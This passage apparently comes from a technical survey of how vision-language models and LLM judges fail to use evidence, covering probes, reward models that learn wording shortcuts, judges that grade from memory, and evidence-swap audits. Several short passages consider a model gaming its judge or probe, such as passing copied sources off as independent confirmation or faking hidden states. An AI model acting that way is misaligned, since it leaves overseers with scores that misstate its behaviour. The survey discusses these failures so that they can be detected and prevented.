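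Attention is also an imperfect sign that a model used the evidence. Cho, Kim and colleagues warn that a model can attend strongly to an image and still give an unsupported answer, and many of LookBack's remaining errors involve comparing objects that the model did refer to. Low attention doesn't necessarily mean that a model ignored the image, because it may take the information it needs early on and then work from its own notes, as in Osaka and colleagues' counting experiment.

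### Which weaknesses researchers have tested

All these methods need access to a model's internal activity, so an outside judge cannot apply them to a commercial model available only through an API, though its developer could. Brink and colleagues note that each model needs its own probe, and that retraining the model often means training a new one.

Researchers have only partly tested the effect of faulty labels. Brink and colleagues come closest, with their contradictory passages. *Mirage Probes* has no comparable check, but one could be added by editing the image and seeing whether the answers the probe flags are the ones that stay the same.

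A probe may also detect an unusual input instead of reliance on priors. BICR could reduce its ranking penalty by learning to recognize black images. Khanmohammadi and colleagues tried white, noisy, blurred and scrambled images on one model and found that training with black ones worked best, but that may be partly because black images are easy to recognize. The test with natural images is more reassuring. On questions where the swap didn't change the answer, BICR's confidence was more accurate than the alternatives' in 31 of 35 comparisons, and a detector for black images would have had no advantage there.

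None of these studies trained a model against its probe or attention score. Doing so might teach the model to use the evidence, or only to produce hidden states that the probe associates with using it. With LookBack, a model could raise its score by attending more to the image while still answering from its prior.

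## Judges that ignore the evidence themselves

A judge usually receives the same evidence as the answering model and can ignore it just as easily. It also sees the answers, which carry cues such as length and level of detail. If better answers tend to be worded in a recognizable way, a judge can agree with people most of the time without using the image or document. Researchers have found reward models that learned such cues in training, prompted judges that favour the fuller answer, and judges that grade answers against their own memory instead of the reference answer in the prompt.

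### Reward models that learn from the wording

Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *The Devil Is in the Details*, built reward models from InternVL2-8B, an open vision-language model, by replacing the part that produces words with one that produces a score. Each training example has an image, a question, two answers and a label for the better one. Training minimizes the loss

L = −log σ(r(better answer) − r(worse answer)),

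where r is the model's score and σ converts the difference to a probability. The loss is small when the better answer scores much higher.

They trained a separate model on each of three datasets and first tested it on new pairs from the same dataset. Average accuracy was 91.4%. It fell by only 2.8 points when they removed the images from the test, 1.4 points when they removed them from training, and 1.2 points when they removed them from both. On a dataset called POVID, the ordinary model got every pair right, and a model that never received an image got 99.5% right.

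POVID creates its worse answers by inserting false details into correct ones. These details are often irrelevant to the question, so a model can learn to penalize irrelevance without checking whether the details are true. Length explains little of the text-only models' accuracy, which fell only slightly when Li and colleagues balanced the test sets so that the better answer was the longer one half the time.

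The tests on unfamiliar data are more informative than the scores without images, which are only blind baselines. When Li and colleagues tested each model on the other two datasets, average accuracy fell to 68.1%, and the POVID model scored as low as 47.8%, slightly below the 50% expected by chance.

They then split each unfamiliar test set by whether a text-only model with the same training data got the pair right. The models that had the images were on average 39.5 points less accurate on the pairs the text-only model got wrong. A gap of that size suggests that the wording strongly influenced the scores, though part of it would probably remain even for a model that used every image, because some pairs are hard for any model and some labels are wrong.

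### Training on the pairs where the wording misleads

Li and colleagues use a text-only model to find the training pairs that need the image. Their method, shortcut-aware training, works as follows:

1. Make two identical copies of the starting model. The main copy receives the images and the other copy receives only the text.
2. For each training pair, calculate the main copy's loss, L, and the text-only copy's loss, L_t.
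3. Give the pair the weight w = L_t / (L + L_t).
4. Train the main copy on w × L, treating w as a fixed number, and train the text-only copy on its own loss.
5. Discard the text-only copy when training ends.

Suppose the main copy scores the better answer one point higher in each of two pairs, so L is 0.31 for both. In the first pair, the text-only copy also favours the better answer, by two points. Its loss is 0.13 and the weight is 0.13 / 0.44, or 0.29. In the second pair, the text-only copy favours the worse answer by one point. Its loss is 1.31 and the weight is 0.81, so the second pair counts almost three times as much.

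The text-only copy can also fail on a pair because the pair's label is wrong. The method then gives that pair more weight than an easy one, much as B-Clean tends to keep questions with wrong answer keys. Including the main copy's loss in the denominator limits this effect, since the weight is one half when both copies have equally high losses.

Average accuracy on unfamiliar data rose from 68.1% to 78.5%, while accuracy on familiar data fell from 91.4% to 90.2%. A small loss on familiar data is expected because the shortcuts worked there. Smaller versions of the model, with 2 and 4 billion parameters, gained 6.4 and 6.8 points on unfamiliar data.

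The reward models were also tested on picking the best of 64 answers that InternVL2-8B wrote to each question. On MM-Vet, a general test of vision-language models, InternVL2-8B scored 43.4 without selection. It scored 39.9 when an ordinary reward model trained on the RLHF-V dataset chose the answers, and 44.5 when the shortcut-aware version did. GPT-4o graded the answers in this test, and it also has a weakness as a judge.

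### Judges that prefer the fuller answer

Prompted judges can rely on wording too. In *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) asked six models which of two answers about an image was better and compared their choices with people's. On one benchmark, GPT-4o agreed with people on 66.5% of pairs with the image and 65.5% without it, so it kept 94% of its above-chance accuracy without the image. Across the six models and two benchmarks, the image never raised agreement by more than about 4 points, and two models did slightly better without it on one benchmark.

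Zou and colleagues trace this to what they call informativeness bias. They had GPT-4o read each question and its two answers, without the image, and pick the more informative answer, judging by helpfulness, relevance, depth and detail. They then split the pairs by whether people had preferred that answer and calculated

bias = accuracy when the fuller answer is right − accuracy when the fuller answer is wrong,

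where "right" means that people preferred it. A judge that is equally accurate on both groups has a bias of zero.

As a judge, GPT-4o was right on 85.3% of pairs in the first group and 26.3% in the second, a bias of 59 points. Greater difficulty alone would push accuracy in the second group towards 50%, but the judge fell well below that, choosing the fuller answer almost three times out of four when people had rejected it. The overall score stayed respectable because the fuller answer was wrong in only 32% of the benchmark's pairs. If it were wrong in half of them, GPT-4o would score about 56%.

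Fuller answers are usually longer, and earlier research found that judges favour long answers. When Zou and colleagues kept only pairs of similar length, GPT-4o's bias fell to 44.6 points, so length accounts for some, but not most, of the effect.

In one example, a judge compared two answers to a question about the name of a park in an image. One answer said that the name isn't visible, and the other gave a name and claimed that it is inscribed on a bench. The judge chose the second answer, although the same model, when asked the question directly, replied that the image doesn't show the name. In such cases the judge can read the image but doesn't use what it finds in its verdict. Common judging instructions may contribute, because they list accuracy alongside helpfulness, relevance, depth and detail, and only accuracy requires looking at the image.

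### Correcting the answers before comparing them

An obvious remedy is to have the judge answer the question first and then compare both answers with its own. This reduced GPT-4o's bias but also lowered its overall accuracy, because it began to reject true details that its own answer had left out. Zou and colleagues therefore developed BIRCH, in which the judge

1. checks each answer against the image, correcting errors and removing claims that the image doesn't support,
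2. merges the corrected answers into a single reference, and
3. compares the original answers with that reference.

In one example, an answer identifies an aircraft as a Boeing 747, which the image doesn't establish. The judge changes this to "a commercial airliner" and notes that it can't confirm the model. The resulting reference is about as detailed as the answers, so the judge can check each of their details against it. The table gives GPT-4o's results on the same benchmark.

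| Method | All pairs | Fuller answer right | Fuller answer wrong | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary judging | 66.5% | 85.3% | 26.3% | 59.0 |
| Comparison with the judge's own answer | 65.1% | 80.7% | 31.8% | 48.9 |
| BIRCH | 75.8% | 90.1% | 45.3% | 44.8 |

Zou and colleagues report that, across the models they tested, BIRCH reduced bias by up to 17 percentage points and raised accuracy by up to 9.8. The smallest gain was about 2.6 points. BIRCH needs one extra call to the model, which roughly doubled the time per pair in their test, from 3.9 to 7.5 seconds. The extra call alone probably doesn't explain the gains, because having the judge first write its own answer or a caption for the image brought little or no improvement.

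A large bias remains even with BIRCH. When the wrong answer was fuller, GPT-4o still chose it more often than the right one. The same model writes the reference and makes the comparison, so errors it misses in the first step stay in the reference. This may be why weak vision models such as LLaVA-1.5-13B gained only about 3 points.

### Planted errors

Another way to test a judge is to put a known error into a correct answer and see whether the verdict changes. For *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2026), Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro write correct answers to questions about images and then alter them. Human annotators checked the results and kept 1,253 altered answers with a real error, such as a labrador in place of a dalmatian, and 473 with a harmless change, such as a paraphrase. The judges were Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and the open model Qwen3.5-397B.

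The table shows the range across the four judges. A judge that scores one answer at a time counts as detecting the error if its score changes at all. A judge that compares two answers has to choose the correct one, and a judge that has the correct answer as a reference has to give the altered answer less than full marks.

| Method | Errors detected | Harmless changes that affected the verdict |
|---|---|---|
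| Scoring one answer | 56–68% | 50–57% |
| Scoring one answer on several named qualities | 67–75% | 58–74% |
| Comparing two answers | 77–87% | 82–87% |
| Scoring against the correct answer | 78–85% | 74–83% |

The study's headline result, that judges sometimes miss more than half of the errors, comes from a separate test on generated images. On written answers, the highest miss rate was 48%, for a judge that scored answers one at a time using a general rubric.

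The detection rates probably overstate how often the judges found the error. Khan and colleagues treat the reactions to harmless changes as a separate weakness, but those reactions are also a control for the detection rates, and the two columns are close. A judge that scores one answer at a time changes its score after at least half of the harmless changes, so many of its apparent detections may be ordinary instability. A judge that compares two answers, which Khan and colleagues conclude is the most reliable method, nearly always picks a winner, even when the answers should tie. Some of these reactions may be justified, because some changes that the annotators considered harmless may have made the answers slightly worse.

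When scoring single answers, the judges had the most trouble with errors about what is visible in the image and errors of context or culture, such as candles in place of the traditional oil lamps at Diwali. These answers are still fluent, so their wording doesn't reveal the errors. More reasoning didn't reliably help, and sometimes a judge mentioned the error in its explanation but left the score unchanged.

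Whether a judge catches a planted error doesn't show whether it looked at the image. A judge that misses an error may have looked at the image and misread it. Some planted errors also contradict themselves, such as a bridge described as both open and closed, so a judge could reject them from the text alone.

### Judges that rely on memory instead of the reference

Many judges receive a reference answer and decide whether another answer matches it. A judge with prior knowledge of the subject can instead grade the answer against that knowledge. When the reference agrees with the judge's prior knowledge, as it usually does, both methods produce the same verdict.

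To separate judges that use the reference from those that rely on their priors, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, replaced correct references with false ones. Each question had an original reference, a swapped one, and a full-sentence answer to match each. The judge graded all four combinations, and should accept the two that match and reject the other two. The drop in accuracy from the original to the swapped reference measures how much the swap disrupts the judge.

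One question asks who Mowgli's main enemy is in *The Jungle Book*. The reference answer was replaced with Bing Russell, an actor, and the answer being judged also says Bing Russell. GPT-4o wrote in its reasoning that the correct answer should be Shere Khan and marked the answer incorrect, although it matched the reference exactly.

Lee and colleagues tested 13 judges on four sets of factual questions. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy four of the judges lost when the original reference was replaced with a random name, number or other item of the same type.

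| Judge | NQ-Open | SciQ | PopQA | FreshQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37.3 | 48.7 | 27.1 | 32.8 |
| Qwen3-30B | 28.9 | 49.3 | 13.0 | 28.4 |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning version | 7.2 | 13.8 | 1.9 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5 | 2.8 | 2.3 | 0.4 | 2.4 |

Most of GPT-4o's mistakes were false rejections. On SciQ, a set of school-level science questions, GPT-4o accepted only 14% of the answers that matched a swapped reference. GPT-5 made few mistakes, and most of those on NQ-Open were false acceptances of true answers that didn't match the reference. GPT-5 lost hardly any accuracy by Lee and colleagues' own figures, although they say that all the judges lost a substantial amount. Size alone didn't help the open models, but the versions trained to reason did much better on most of the sets.

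Asking an ordinary model to reason before its verdict is less effective. With random swaps on SciQ, reasoning first increased GPT-4o's loss from 48.7 to 66.2 points, apparently because the model used the reasoning to recall the true answer. With plausible false references, it reduced the loss from 22.0 to 17.8. Explicitly telling the model to use only the reference cut the loss from random swaps to 34.1, which is still large.

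### The strength of the judge's belief

Lee and colleagues also ran a version in which the swapped reference was the judge's own wrong answer to the question. The loss of accuracy almost disappeared. They infer that judges can follow the grading instructions and fail only when the reference contradicts their priors.

The result fits that explanation, but it also shows that a contradiction isn't enough to make a judge disregard the reference. On these questions the original reference contradicts the judge's answer, so a judge that always followed its own answer should have done badly with that reference. The actual judge did about equally well with both references. It probably has to be confident in its answer too, and it was presumably less confident in the answers it got wrong.

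Two other results in the study support the same conclusion. Judges lost less accuracy on questions about facts that change quickly, which they are less likely to have memorized firmly. They lost more accuracy when the swapped reference was a famous person than when it was an obscure one.

Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, suggest that the problem may get worse as models get stronger. They found that GPT-4o, grading answers against a reference, agreed with people less (kappa 0.79) than people agreed with each other (0.90). The comparison covered only 50 examples, so the difference could be chance. They tested the newer GPT-5.2 only as an answering model, not as a judge. When told to answer from a passage alone, it was about 31 points less accurate if the passage contradicted its memory with an implausible claim than if the passage agreed with its memory.

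Their other evidence about GPT-5.2 points in the opposite direction. When they told it to ignore the passage and answer from memory, its accuracy fell from 89.2% with an agreeing passage to 33.7% with a plausible contradictory one, so it relied on the text too much. GPT-5's losses were also small in Lee and colleagues' direct test of judging, so the prediction that stronger judges will be more biased has little support so far.

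### When a judge should overrule its reference

References are sometimes wrong, and a judge that follows them without checking will reward false answers. Zou and colleagues, for instance, had to correct human labelling errors in their benchmarks by hand. One could therefore defend GPT-4o's verdict on Mowgli, since Bing Russell is plainly not the right answer.

If the aim is to find out whether answers are true, the defence holds only when the judge is more reliable than the reference on that kind of question. Suppose the references are right 98% of the time, the judge is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. In 1,000 questions, the judge would be right and the reference wrong on 18, and the reverse would be true on 98. A judge that overruled the reference in all of these cases would be wrong about five times out of six. It could do better by overruling only when it is nearly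 certain, and a random swap creates the kind of absurd reference that would justify certainty. Lee and colleagues' plausible swaps are therefore the fairer test of this defence, and GPT-4o still lost 8 to 22 points on them.

The defence fails when the reference is correct by definition. If a tester has edited the lease to give five months' notice, a judge that marks "five months" wrong because the usual notice is two months penalizes the model for using the evidence. The same happens when a fact has changed since the judge was trained, because the newer reference will look like a mistake.

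The basis for a judge's objection also matters. A judge that rejects the answer key because of what it sees in an X-ray is using the evidence, while one that rejects it because most patients have a different diagnosis is relying on its prior.

In either case, the judge can report the conflict separately instead of changing the grade. Sun and colleagues describe a passage that recommends motor oil for toothache. The question was whether a toothache can be treated at home, and the reference answer was yes. GPT-4o marked a response incorrect because it repeated the dangerous advice, although it agreed with the reference. A judge could record the match and also warn that the advice is harmful. Developers would then know whether to correct the model or the source.

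### An audit for any judge

A developer can check a judge for all of these faults with a set of answer pairs in which the evidence decides which answer is better. For the lease, one answer says that the notice period is two months and the other says five. Both should be equally detailed, or the wrong one should be the more detailed in half of the pairs. The developer then runs the judge under four conditions:

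1. **Original evidence.** The lease gives two months, so the first answer should win.
2. **No evidence.** The judge receives only the question and the two answers. If its accuracy stays well above 50%, the wording or its general knowledge is giving the answers away.
3. **Swapped evidence.** The lease now gives five months, so the second answer should win. If the judge also receives a reference answer, the developer changes that as well.
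4. **Irrelevant change.** The lease has a different cleaning charge, and the first answer should still win.

The comparison between the first and third conditions matters most. A judge that ignores the lease gives the same verdict in both, so it is right once per pair and scores 50% over the two conditions, however good its prior is. If a judge is right on all 100 pairs with the original lease but only 10 with the swapped one, it followed the lease in at most 10 cases. The fourth condition shows how many of those 10 reversals could be due to instability.

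If the judge gives scores instead of choosing a winner, the developer can subtract an answer's score with the swapped evidence from its score with the original. For example, the answer "two months" might get 4.5 out of 5 with the original lease and 4.3 with the swapped one. If repeated runs on the same lease differ by 0.3, that 0.2 difference is too small to count, and changing the clause had no measurable effect.

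When a verdict doesn't reverse, the developer can ask the judge for the notice period in the swapped lease. If it replies "five months", it can read the clause but didn't apply it when judging, and a procedure like BIRCH may help. If it replies "two months", it can't yet be trusted to read the lease, and changing how it compares answers is unlikely to be enough.

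## Building and training a judge of evidence use

A judge that passes this audit reads the evidence, but it may still be unable to tell whether another model did. Training can't enable it to detect a difference that is absent from its input, so developers need to choose the input before they choose a training method.

### The limit for a judge that only reads

Suppose a judge has to separate grounded answers from prior-only ones by their text. Let S be the set of texts it calls grounded, P(S) the share of grounded answers that fall in S, and Q(S) the share of prior-only answers that do. Its balanced accuracy averages the share of grounded answers it accepts and the share of prior-only answers it rejects:

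½ × [P(S) + 1 − Q(S)] = ½ + ½ × [P(S) − Q(S)].

The total variation distance (TV) between the two distributions of text is the largest value of P(S) − Q(S) over all choices of S. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if no text occurs in both. A judge that sees only the text therefore cannot achieve accuracy above ½ + TV/2.

In an invented example for the question about the lease, 30% of grounded answers quote an unusual detail of the clause, 60% just state the notice period, and 10% add that terms vary. Among prior-only answers, the shares are 10%, 60% and 30%. The best possible judge accepts the answers with the unusual detail and rejects those with the caveat. The plain answers don't help it because they are equally common in both groups. TV is 0.2, so the ceiling on accuracy is 60%. A larger judge or more labeled examples could bring accuracy closer to 60% but not past it.

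The same formula holds if the judge also receives the question and the lease, but P and Q are then joint distributions over the question, lease and answer. TV may be higher in this case, because the judge can check whether the unusual detail is in the clause. But if the model would have written the same supported sentence whether or not it used the lease, the judge can still only guess.

Rerunning the model with different evidence gives a judge information that the answer's text lacks. Suppose, for illustration, that when someone swaps the evidence, a grounded answer changes to match it 80% of the time and a prior-only answer does so 10% of the time. Each time the answer follows the swap, the odds that the original was grounded rise by a factor of 0.8 / 0.1 = 8. If the answer follows three independent swaps, the odds rise by a factor of 8³, so a judge that started at even odds ends at 512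 to 1. Each time the answer doesn't follow the swap, the odds are multiplied by 0.2 / 0.9, so a judge that sees two successes and one failure ends at about 14 to 1. With one swap, a judge can reach at most 85% balanced accuracy. With three, a judge that requires at least two successes reaches 93%.

The assumption that the results are independent is often doubtful. A model that can't read the small print will miss all three edits, even if it used the rest of the lease. If the three results always came out the same, they would provide no more evidence than one, and the odds would be 8 to 1. Varying the edits should help more than repeating one.

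As with random image swaps, an unchanged answer does little to show that a model ignored the evidence if the answer is right for both versions. *Cited but Not Consulted* (2026), an audit of legal reasoning, changes the legal authority that a model must apply and keeps the facts of the case. It therefore treats cases where this change alters the correct verdict as its cleaner test.

### What the labels record

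The main reason to train a judge that needs only one reading is that running three swaps per answer takes a lot of compute. The judge will learn whatever its labels record, or whatever happens to correlate with them.

| Training examples | What the label records | Cues that could leak it |
|---|---|---|
| Answers written with the evidence and answers written without it | Whether the model had the evidence | Hedges, refusals, missing citations |
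| Two correct answers to one question, only one of them well grounded | How the answer treats its sources | Length, and the style of whatever model rewrote one of them |
| One fixed answer with the original evidence and with altered evidence | Whether the evidence supports the answer | Traces of the edit |
| Answers that people have labeled | What a reader can infer | Fluency, or anything else that sways readers |

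Answers written without the evidence are certainly prior-only, but a model given the evidence may still answer from its priors alone. A developer who labels every answer written with the evidence "grounded" will therefore mislabel an unknown share of them. *Mirage Probes* reduces this problem by comparing each response with one written to the same question without the evidence, though its labels are still a proxy for evidence use.

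If both answers in a pair are correct, the judge can't use correctness as a substitute for grounding. *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026) makes similar pairs for several criteria, including hallucination, by changing only the response and keeping the question, the criterion and any retrieved text fixed. The paper's claim that such a pair isolates the criterion is slightly too strong, because a model writes the new response and may introduce its own patterns. Having the same model rewrite both answers would be safer.

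Keeping the answer fixed and altering the evidence removes any cues to the label from the answer. The answer's text then has a TV of zero between the two labels, so a judge that ignores the evidence scores 50%, as in the audit. This is a good way to train a judge to read the evidence, but the labels don't show whether a model used the evidence, because nobody has checked how any model arrived at the answer.

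*Is This Evidence Decision-Critical?* (2026) uses 6,913 pairs of original and edited cases, built from contracts and written rules, to label whether changing a piece of evidence could change the decision. These labels don't show whether a model used the evidence. A good verifier of this kind could work out that clause 2 settles the notice period without establishing whether the answering model relied on it. The paper doesn't label evidence unimportant merely because nobody found an edit that changed the decision.

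People who read a single answer have the same limits as any other judge, but they do better when asked about facts they can observe. *FORT-Searcher* (2026) asked three annotators whether a search agent had proposed the correct answer before any retrieved document supported it. They confirmed this in 89 of 100 records that an automatic indicator had flagged and in 3 of 100 that it had not. These judgments still don't quite show whether the agent used the evidence, because an agent that guesses early might have changed its answer if the search results had contradicted it.

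*Grounding the Score* (2026) checks whether models honestly declare which reasoning steps need the image, using an annotation of those steps. The largest model it mentions failed to declare 1.2% of them. Here too, the label records what the step requires.

Human labels also help identify the mistakes a judge tends to make. In an audit of 420 responses to inputs such as blank or mismatched images, *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* found 41 that a text-only judge called mirages although people thought the model had acknowledged the problem. The judge had no access to the image, so it mistook an accurate description of a black image for an invention. A judge given a short caption of the image made a different mistake in 22 cases, treating an honest description of the wrong image as an attempt to answer the question.

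A developer can also use the ceiling formula to test for leaks, by training a classifier on the parts of the examples that shouldn't reveal the label, such as the answers without their evidence. If the classifier reaches 70% balanced accuracy on new examples, the TV between the two classes on those parts is at least 2 × 0.7 − 1 = 0.4. The developer can then rewrite the examples or give more weight to those the classifier gets wrong, as in shortcut-aware training. Some cues may reflect real differences, such as prior-only answers being vaguer, but a judge that relies on vagueness will fail once a model learns to guess in detail.

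### CSEG-RM, a judge of sources

The most thorough recent attempt to build such training data is by Zhao, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents*. They illustrate the problem with four search agents that all answer "1945". The first cites two independent sources, the second cites three pages that repeat the same source, the third ignores a retrieved document that contradicts the answer, and the fourth cites such a document as if it supported the answer. An outcome reward gives all four full marks.

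The problem is common in at least one real product. Of 256 answers from Tencent's search assistant Yuanbao that had passed an automatic correctness check, 85 cited several pages that traced back to a single origin, and another 32 overlooked a conflict between sources.

The cross-source evidence grounding (CSEG) framework is a decision tree with six layers. The judge works through the layers in order and stops at the first check the answer fails.

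| Layer | Check | Label after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A core claim cites a document that exists and is on the topic | 1 |
| 2 | At least two cited documents support the claim | 2 |
| 3 | Their support comes from at least two independent origins | 3 |
| 4 | The answer acknowledges any real conflict between the sources | 4 |
| 5, sources agree | The conclusion keeps to the scope of the sources | 5 |
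| 5, sources conflict | The answer states which source takes which position | 5 |
| 6, sources conflict | The answer weighs the sources by authority, date and internal consistency | 6 |

An answer that passes every check on its branch gets a 7.

CSEG judges whether the documents support an answer and how the answer handles its sources, but not whether the model used the documents to produce it. The judge receives only the question, the documents and the finished answer, so a model could answer from memory, find two independent documents that agree, cite both and get a 7.

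The order of the checks is also debatable. A careful answer about a lease would get a 2, because there is only one lease to cite. Adding a second page that copies the first raises the label to 3, although the reader learns nothing from it. The tree suits questions about contested facts on the open web better than questions that one authoritative document settles.

### Rewriting answers without leaving a trail

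Real answers rarely reach the lower layers of the tree. In the Yuanbao sample, only 21 of the 256 reached the branch for acknowledged conflicts. Zhao and colleagues therefore made examples from real questions and search results. They identified the core claim, grouped the supporting documents by origin, and added documents when the planned label required something the search results lacked, such as a conflict. A model then rewrote the answer to either fail at the planned layer or pass. This produced 4,607 training answers. Each answer provides one example for every layer it reaches, which gave 17,477 layer examples in total.

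The inserted documents were easy to recognize at first. A simple rule looked for a standard date format, clean text and fewer than 900 Chinese characters. Everything it flagged was an inserted document, and it found 90.5% of them. Since these are the documents that decide several of the labels, a judge could have learned to detect them instead of comparing sources. Zhao and colleagues introduced several controls:

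- They matched the formatting of each inserted document to the other search results for that question. The rule then flagged nothing.
- They inserted documents at random positions and renumbered the whole list. When they had put them at the end, shortening long inputs had cut every inserted document from 33.8% of the edited examples. Random placement reduced this to 4.9%.
- They added the same number of documents, normally two, whatever the label. Before this, anyone who could spot the inserted documents could have predicted the branch of the tree 72.9% of the time just by counting them, against 54.3% for always choosing the most common branch.
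- They required a neutral tone in answers meant to fail at layer 6, because about 81% of the early ones had used emphatic language.

These controls are unusually careful, and the measurements show why they were necessary. But a rule that worked on the old formatting was bound to fail once the formatting changed, so its failure doesn't rule out subtler cues in the rewritten answers. Training a classifier on the answers alone, without the documents, would test for such cues.

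The benchmark, CSEG-Bench, comes from the same procedure applied to different questions. Of 1,856 constructed answers, Gemini 3.1 Pro placed 1,718 on the intended path through the tree. Two other frontier models then tried to reproduce the whole path, and human experts removed 332 examples whose verdicts they disagreed with and 226 that nearly every system got right, leaving 1,160.

### Imitation and reinforcement learning

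Zhao and colleagues trained two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, as judges. In the supervised version, Qwen3-32B generated responses to the layer examples, and the small models learned to imitate the 14,876 responses that reached the right verdict in a usable format. In the reinforcement learning version, the small models generated their own reasoning and received a reward for reaching the right verdict. The training examples for this version were balanced across verdicts at each layer. The table shows how often each judge gave exactly the right final label.

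| Training | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.3% | 42.3% |
| Supervised | 54.7% | 56.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | 73.5% | 76.7% |
| Supervised, then reinforcement learning | 83.9% | 83.3% |

The supervised judges scored only slightly higher than their teacher, which scored 52.3%. Reinforcement learning doesn't depend on a teacher's skill, which probably explains much of its advantage. Of the untrained models compared, only GLM-5.3-Flash, at 86.6%, did better than the best small judge. It also wrote more than six times as much text per verdict, which matters when a judge has to score every answer in a training run.

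Judges trained the same way on unaltered answers from Qwen3-8B, instead of the constructed ones, were less accurate by 12.6 points for the 4B model and 20.2 points for the 8B. Zhao and colleagues conclude that natural answers lack the necessary training signal. Natural answers do contain few examples from the deeper layers, but the test consists of constructed answers, which favours the judges trained on them.

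Accuracy also varied between layers. The 4B judge had an F1 of 0.98 on the check for attributing a conflict, among answers that reach it, and 0.71 on the check for scope, which requires comparing the meaning of a claim with its sources. The near-perfect score is less impressive than it looks, because it is fairly easy to see from the wording whether an answer names its conflicting sources.

### Using the judge's labels as a reward

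To test whether the judge could improve another model, Zhao and colleagues used it to train Qwen3-8B. They fixed the question, the search and the retrieved documents, so the model could change only its final answer. The reward was (label − 1) / 6, with no reward for correctness. Gemini 3.1 Pro then used the same six-layer tree to label the model's answers to 512 questions, comparing answers from before training with those from after 200 steps. The mean label rose from 2.83 to 4.19, and the share of answers labeled 5 or higher rose from 19.1% to 40.2%. A less accurate reward model produced a smaller improvement in that share, by about ten points.

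Much of the gain may come from adding citations. Before training, 186 answers failed the first layer, which requires a valid citation, and afterwards only 20 did. Among the answers that passed, the mean label rose from 3.88 to 4.32. If the model had only learned to cite, and the newly cited answers had scored like those that already passed, the overall mean would have risen to about 3.77, which would account for roughly two thirds of the improvement. The rest suggests that the model handled sources somewhat better. Neither part of the gain shows that the documents had more influence on what the model answered. Swapping the documents and running the trained model again would test that.

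A model might also learn to fool the judge. Zhao and colleagues propose a check based on an "honest ceiling". If all the support in the retrieved documents traces back to one origin, no truthful answer can get a label above 3. A higher label means that the judge erred or that the model has learned to present copies as independent confirmation. The check is good because it needs no new labels for the answers, only a grouping of the documents by origin. They give no results for it, so the size of any such inflation is unknown.

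### MJ1 and the order of the answers

CSEG-RM works with text. For images, Kumar, Feng and Tang (2026), in *MJ1*, start from evidence that models pay less and less attention to an image as they write, which is a problem for a judge that gives its scores at the end. Their judge compares two responses, either of which may contain images, in five steps:

1. It describes the images.
2. It lists the claims in each response.
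3. It checks the claims against its descriptions.
4. It assesses both responses on criteria for the task.
5. It gives each a score from 1 to 10, with no ties.

The judge writes the descriptions early, while its attention to the image is still high, and refers back to them in later steps. But the descriptions aren't fully independent of the responses, because both responses are already in the judge's prompt.

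Kumar and colleagues trained the open model Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B on worked examples and then by reinforcement learning. The reward has three parts, with up to 0.2 for the format, 1 for choosing the right response and 1 for consistency. To measure consistency, the training program swaps responses A and B, both in the input and in the judge's notes from the first three steps. The judge then repeats only the last two steps and earns the point if it prefers the same response under its new label.

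Kumar and colleagues call this a counterfactual consistency reward, but it changes only the order of the responses, not the evidence. It penalizes position bias, which was a real problem because the judge had been choosing response A about twice as often as response B. A judge that always prefers the longer response would still receive the reward every time without looking at an image. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that a judge could in principle produce such "consistency theater", though they consider it difficult. A reward for using evidence would require the judge to choose correctly on both the original image and a version changed so that the other response is better.

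On MMRB2, a benchmark of 4,000 response pairs, MJ1 was right 77.0% of the time, compared with 58.5% for the model it started from and 76.3% for Gemini 3 Pro. The lead over Gemini is too small to mean much. MJ1 was better at judging generated and edited images, and worse on answers that mix text and images and on visual reasoning.

The ablations don't explain the large gain over the starting model, because Kumar and colleagues ran them only before training. On 500 pairs per task, the five-step prompt raised accuracy from 62.4% to 66.2% for image editing and from 53.4% to 55.1% for reasoning. The reasoning gain could easily be chance. When they gave the untrained judge shuffled or blank images, its accuracy fell close to guessing. The drop suggests that the judge used the images, but in the editing task the responses are themselves images, so a judge without them may have had little left to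 compare. The trained judge needs the same test, ideally on written answers about a photograph.

### Judges that learn from labels of use

A developer can train a judge to recognize evidence use itself with labels taken from reruns of the answering model. At least three projects from 2026 do this, all with text.

*Did the Model Use That?* (Zhou, Sang and colleagues, 2026) labels whether a piece of information, such as a retrieved passage, influenced a model's answer. The model answers a question once with information that points to some answer, then four more times without it. The information counts as influential if the model gave the suggested answer with it and at most once without it. It counts as not influential if the model gave that answer three or four times without it, or didn't give it when the information was present. The paper discards the cases in between. The labels are noisy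 near the boundary. If a model gives the suggested answer with the information but would give it half the time anyway, the information has a 31% chance of being labeled influential and a 31% chance of being labeled not influential.

The labels are used to train the answering model to report on itself, so the result isn't a separate judge. One of the controls, training on the same examples with shuffled labels, would still suit any judge. It left balanced accuracy at 50%, against 86% with the real labels, so the model hadn't gained merely from learning the format.

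Levy, Goldberg and Stickland (2026), in *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, train a separate judge. They run a reasoning model ten times on a problem, then ten more times for each part of the problem, with that part removed. Each part's label is how much removing it lowers the rate of the original answer. The judge, which they call a behavior forecaster, starts as a copy of the answering model. It reads the problem, the reasoning and the answer from a single run, then the problem again, and predicts a score for each part.

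For the small model Qwen3.5-2B, these predictions had a rank correlation of 0.65 with the labels, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.52 and GPT-5.4 reached 0.42 when they read the same text, using more than 10,000 times as much computation by estimate. Text can evidently contain signs of evidence use that a capable but untrained reader misses. This is consistent with the ceiling, which limits how much any reader could extract, since a particular reader may extract less.

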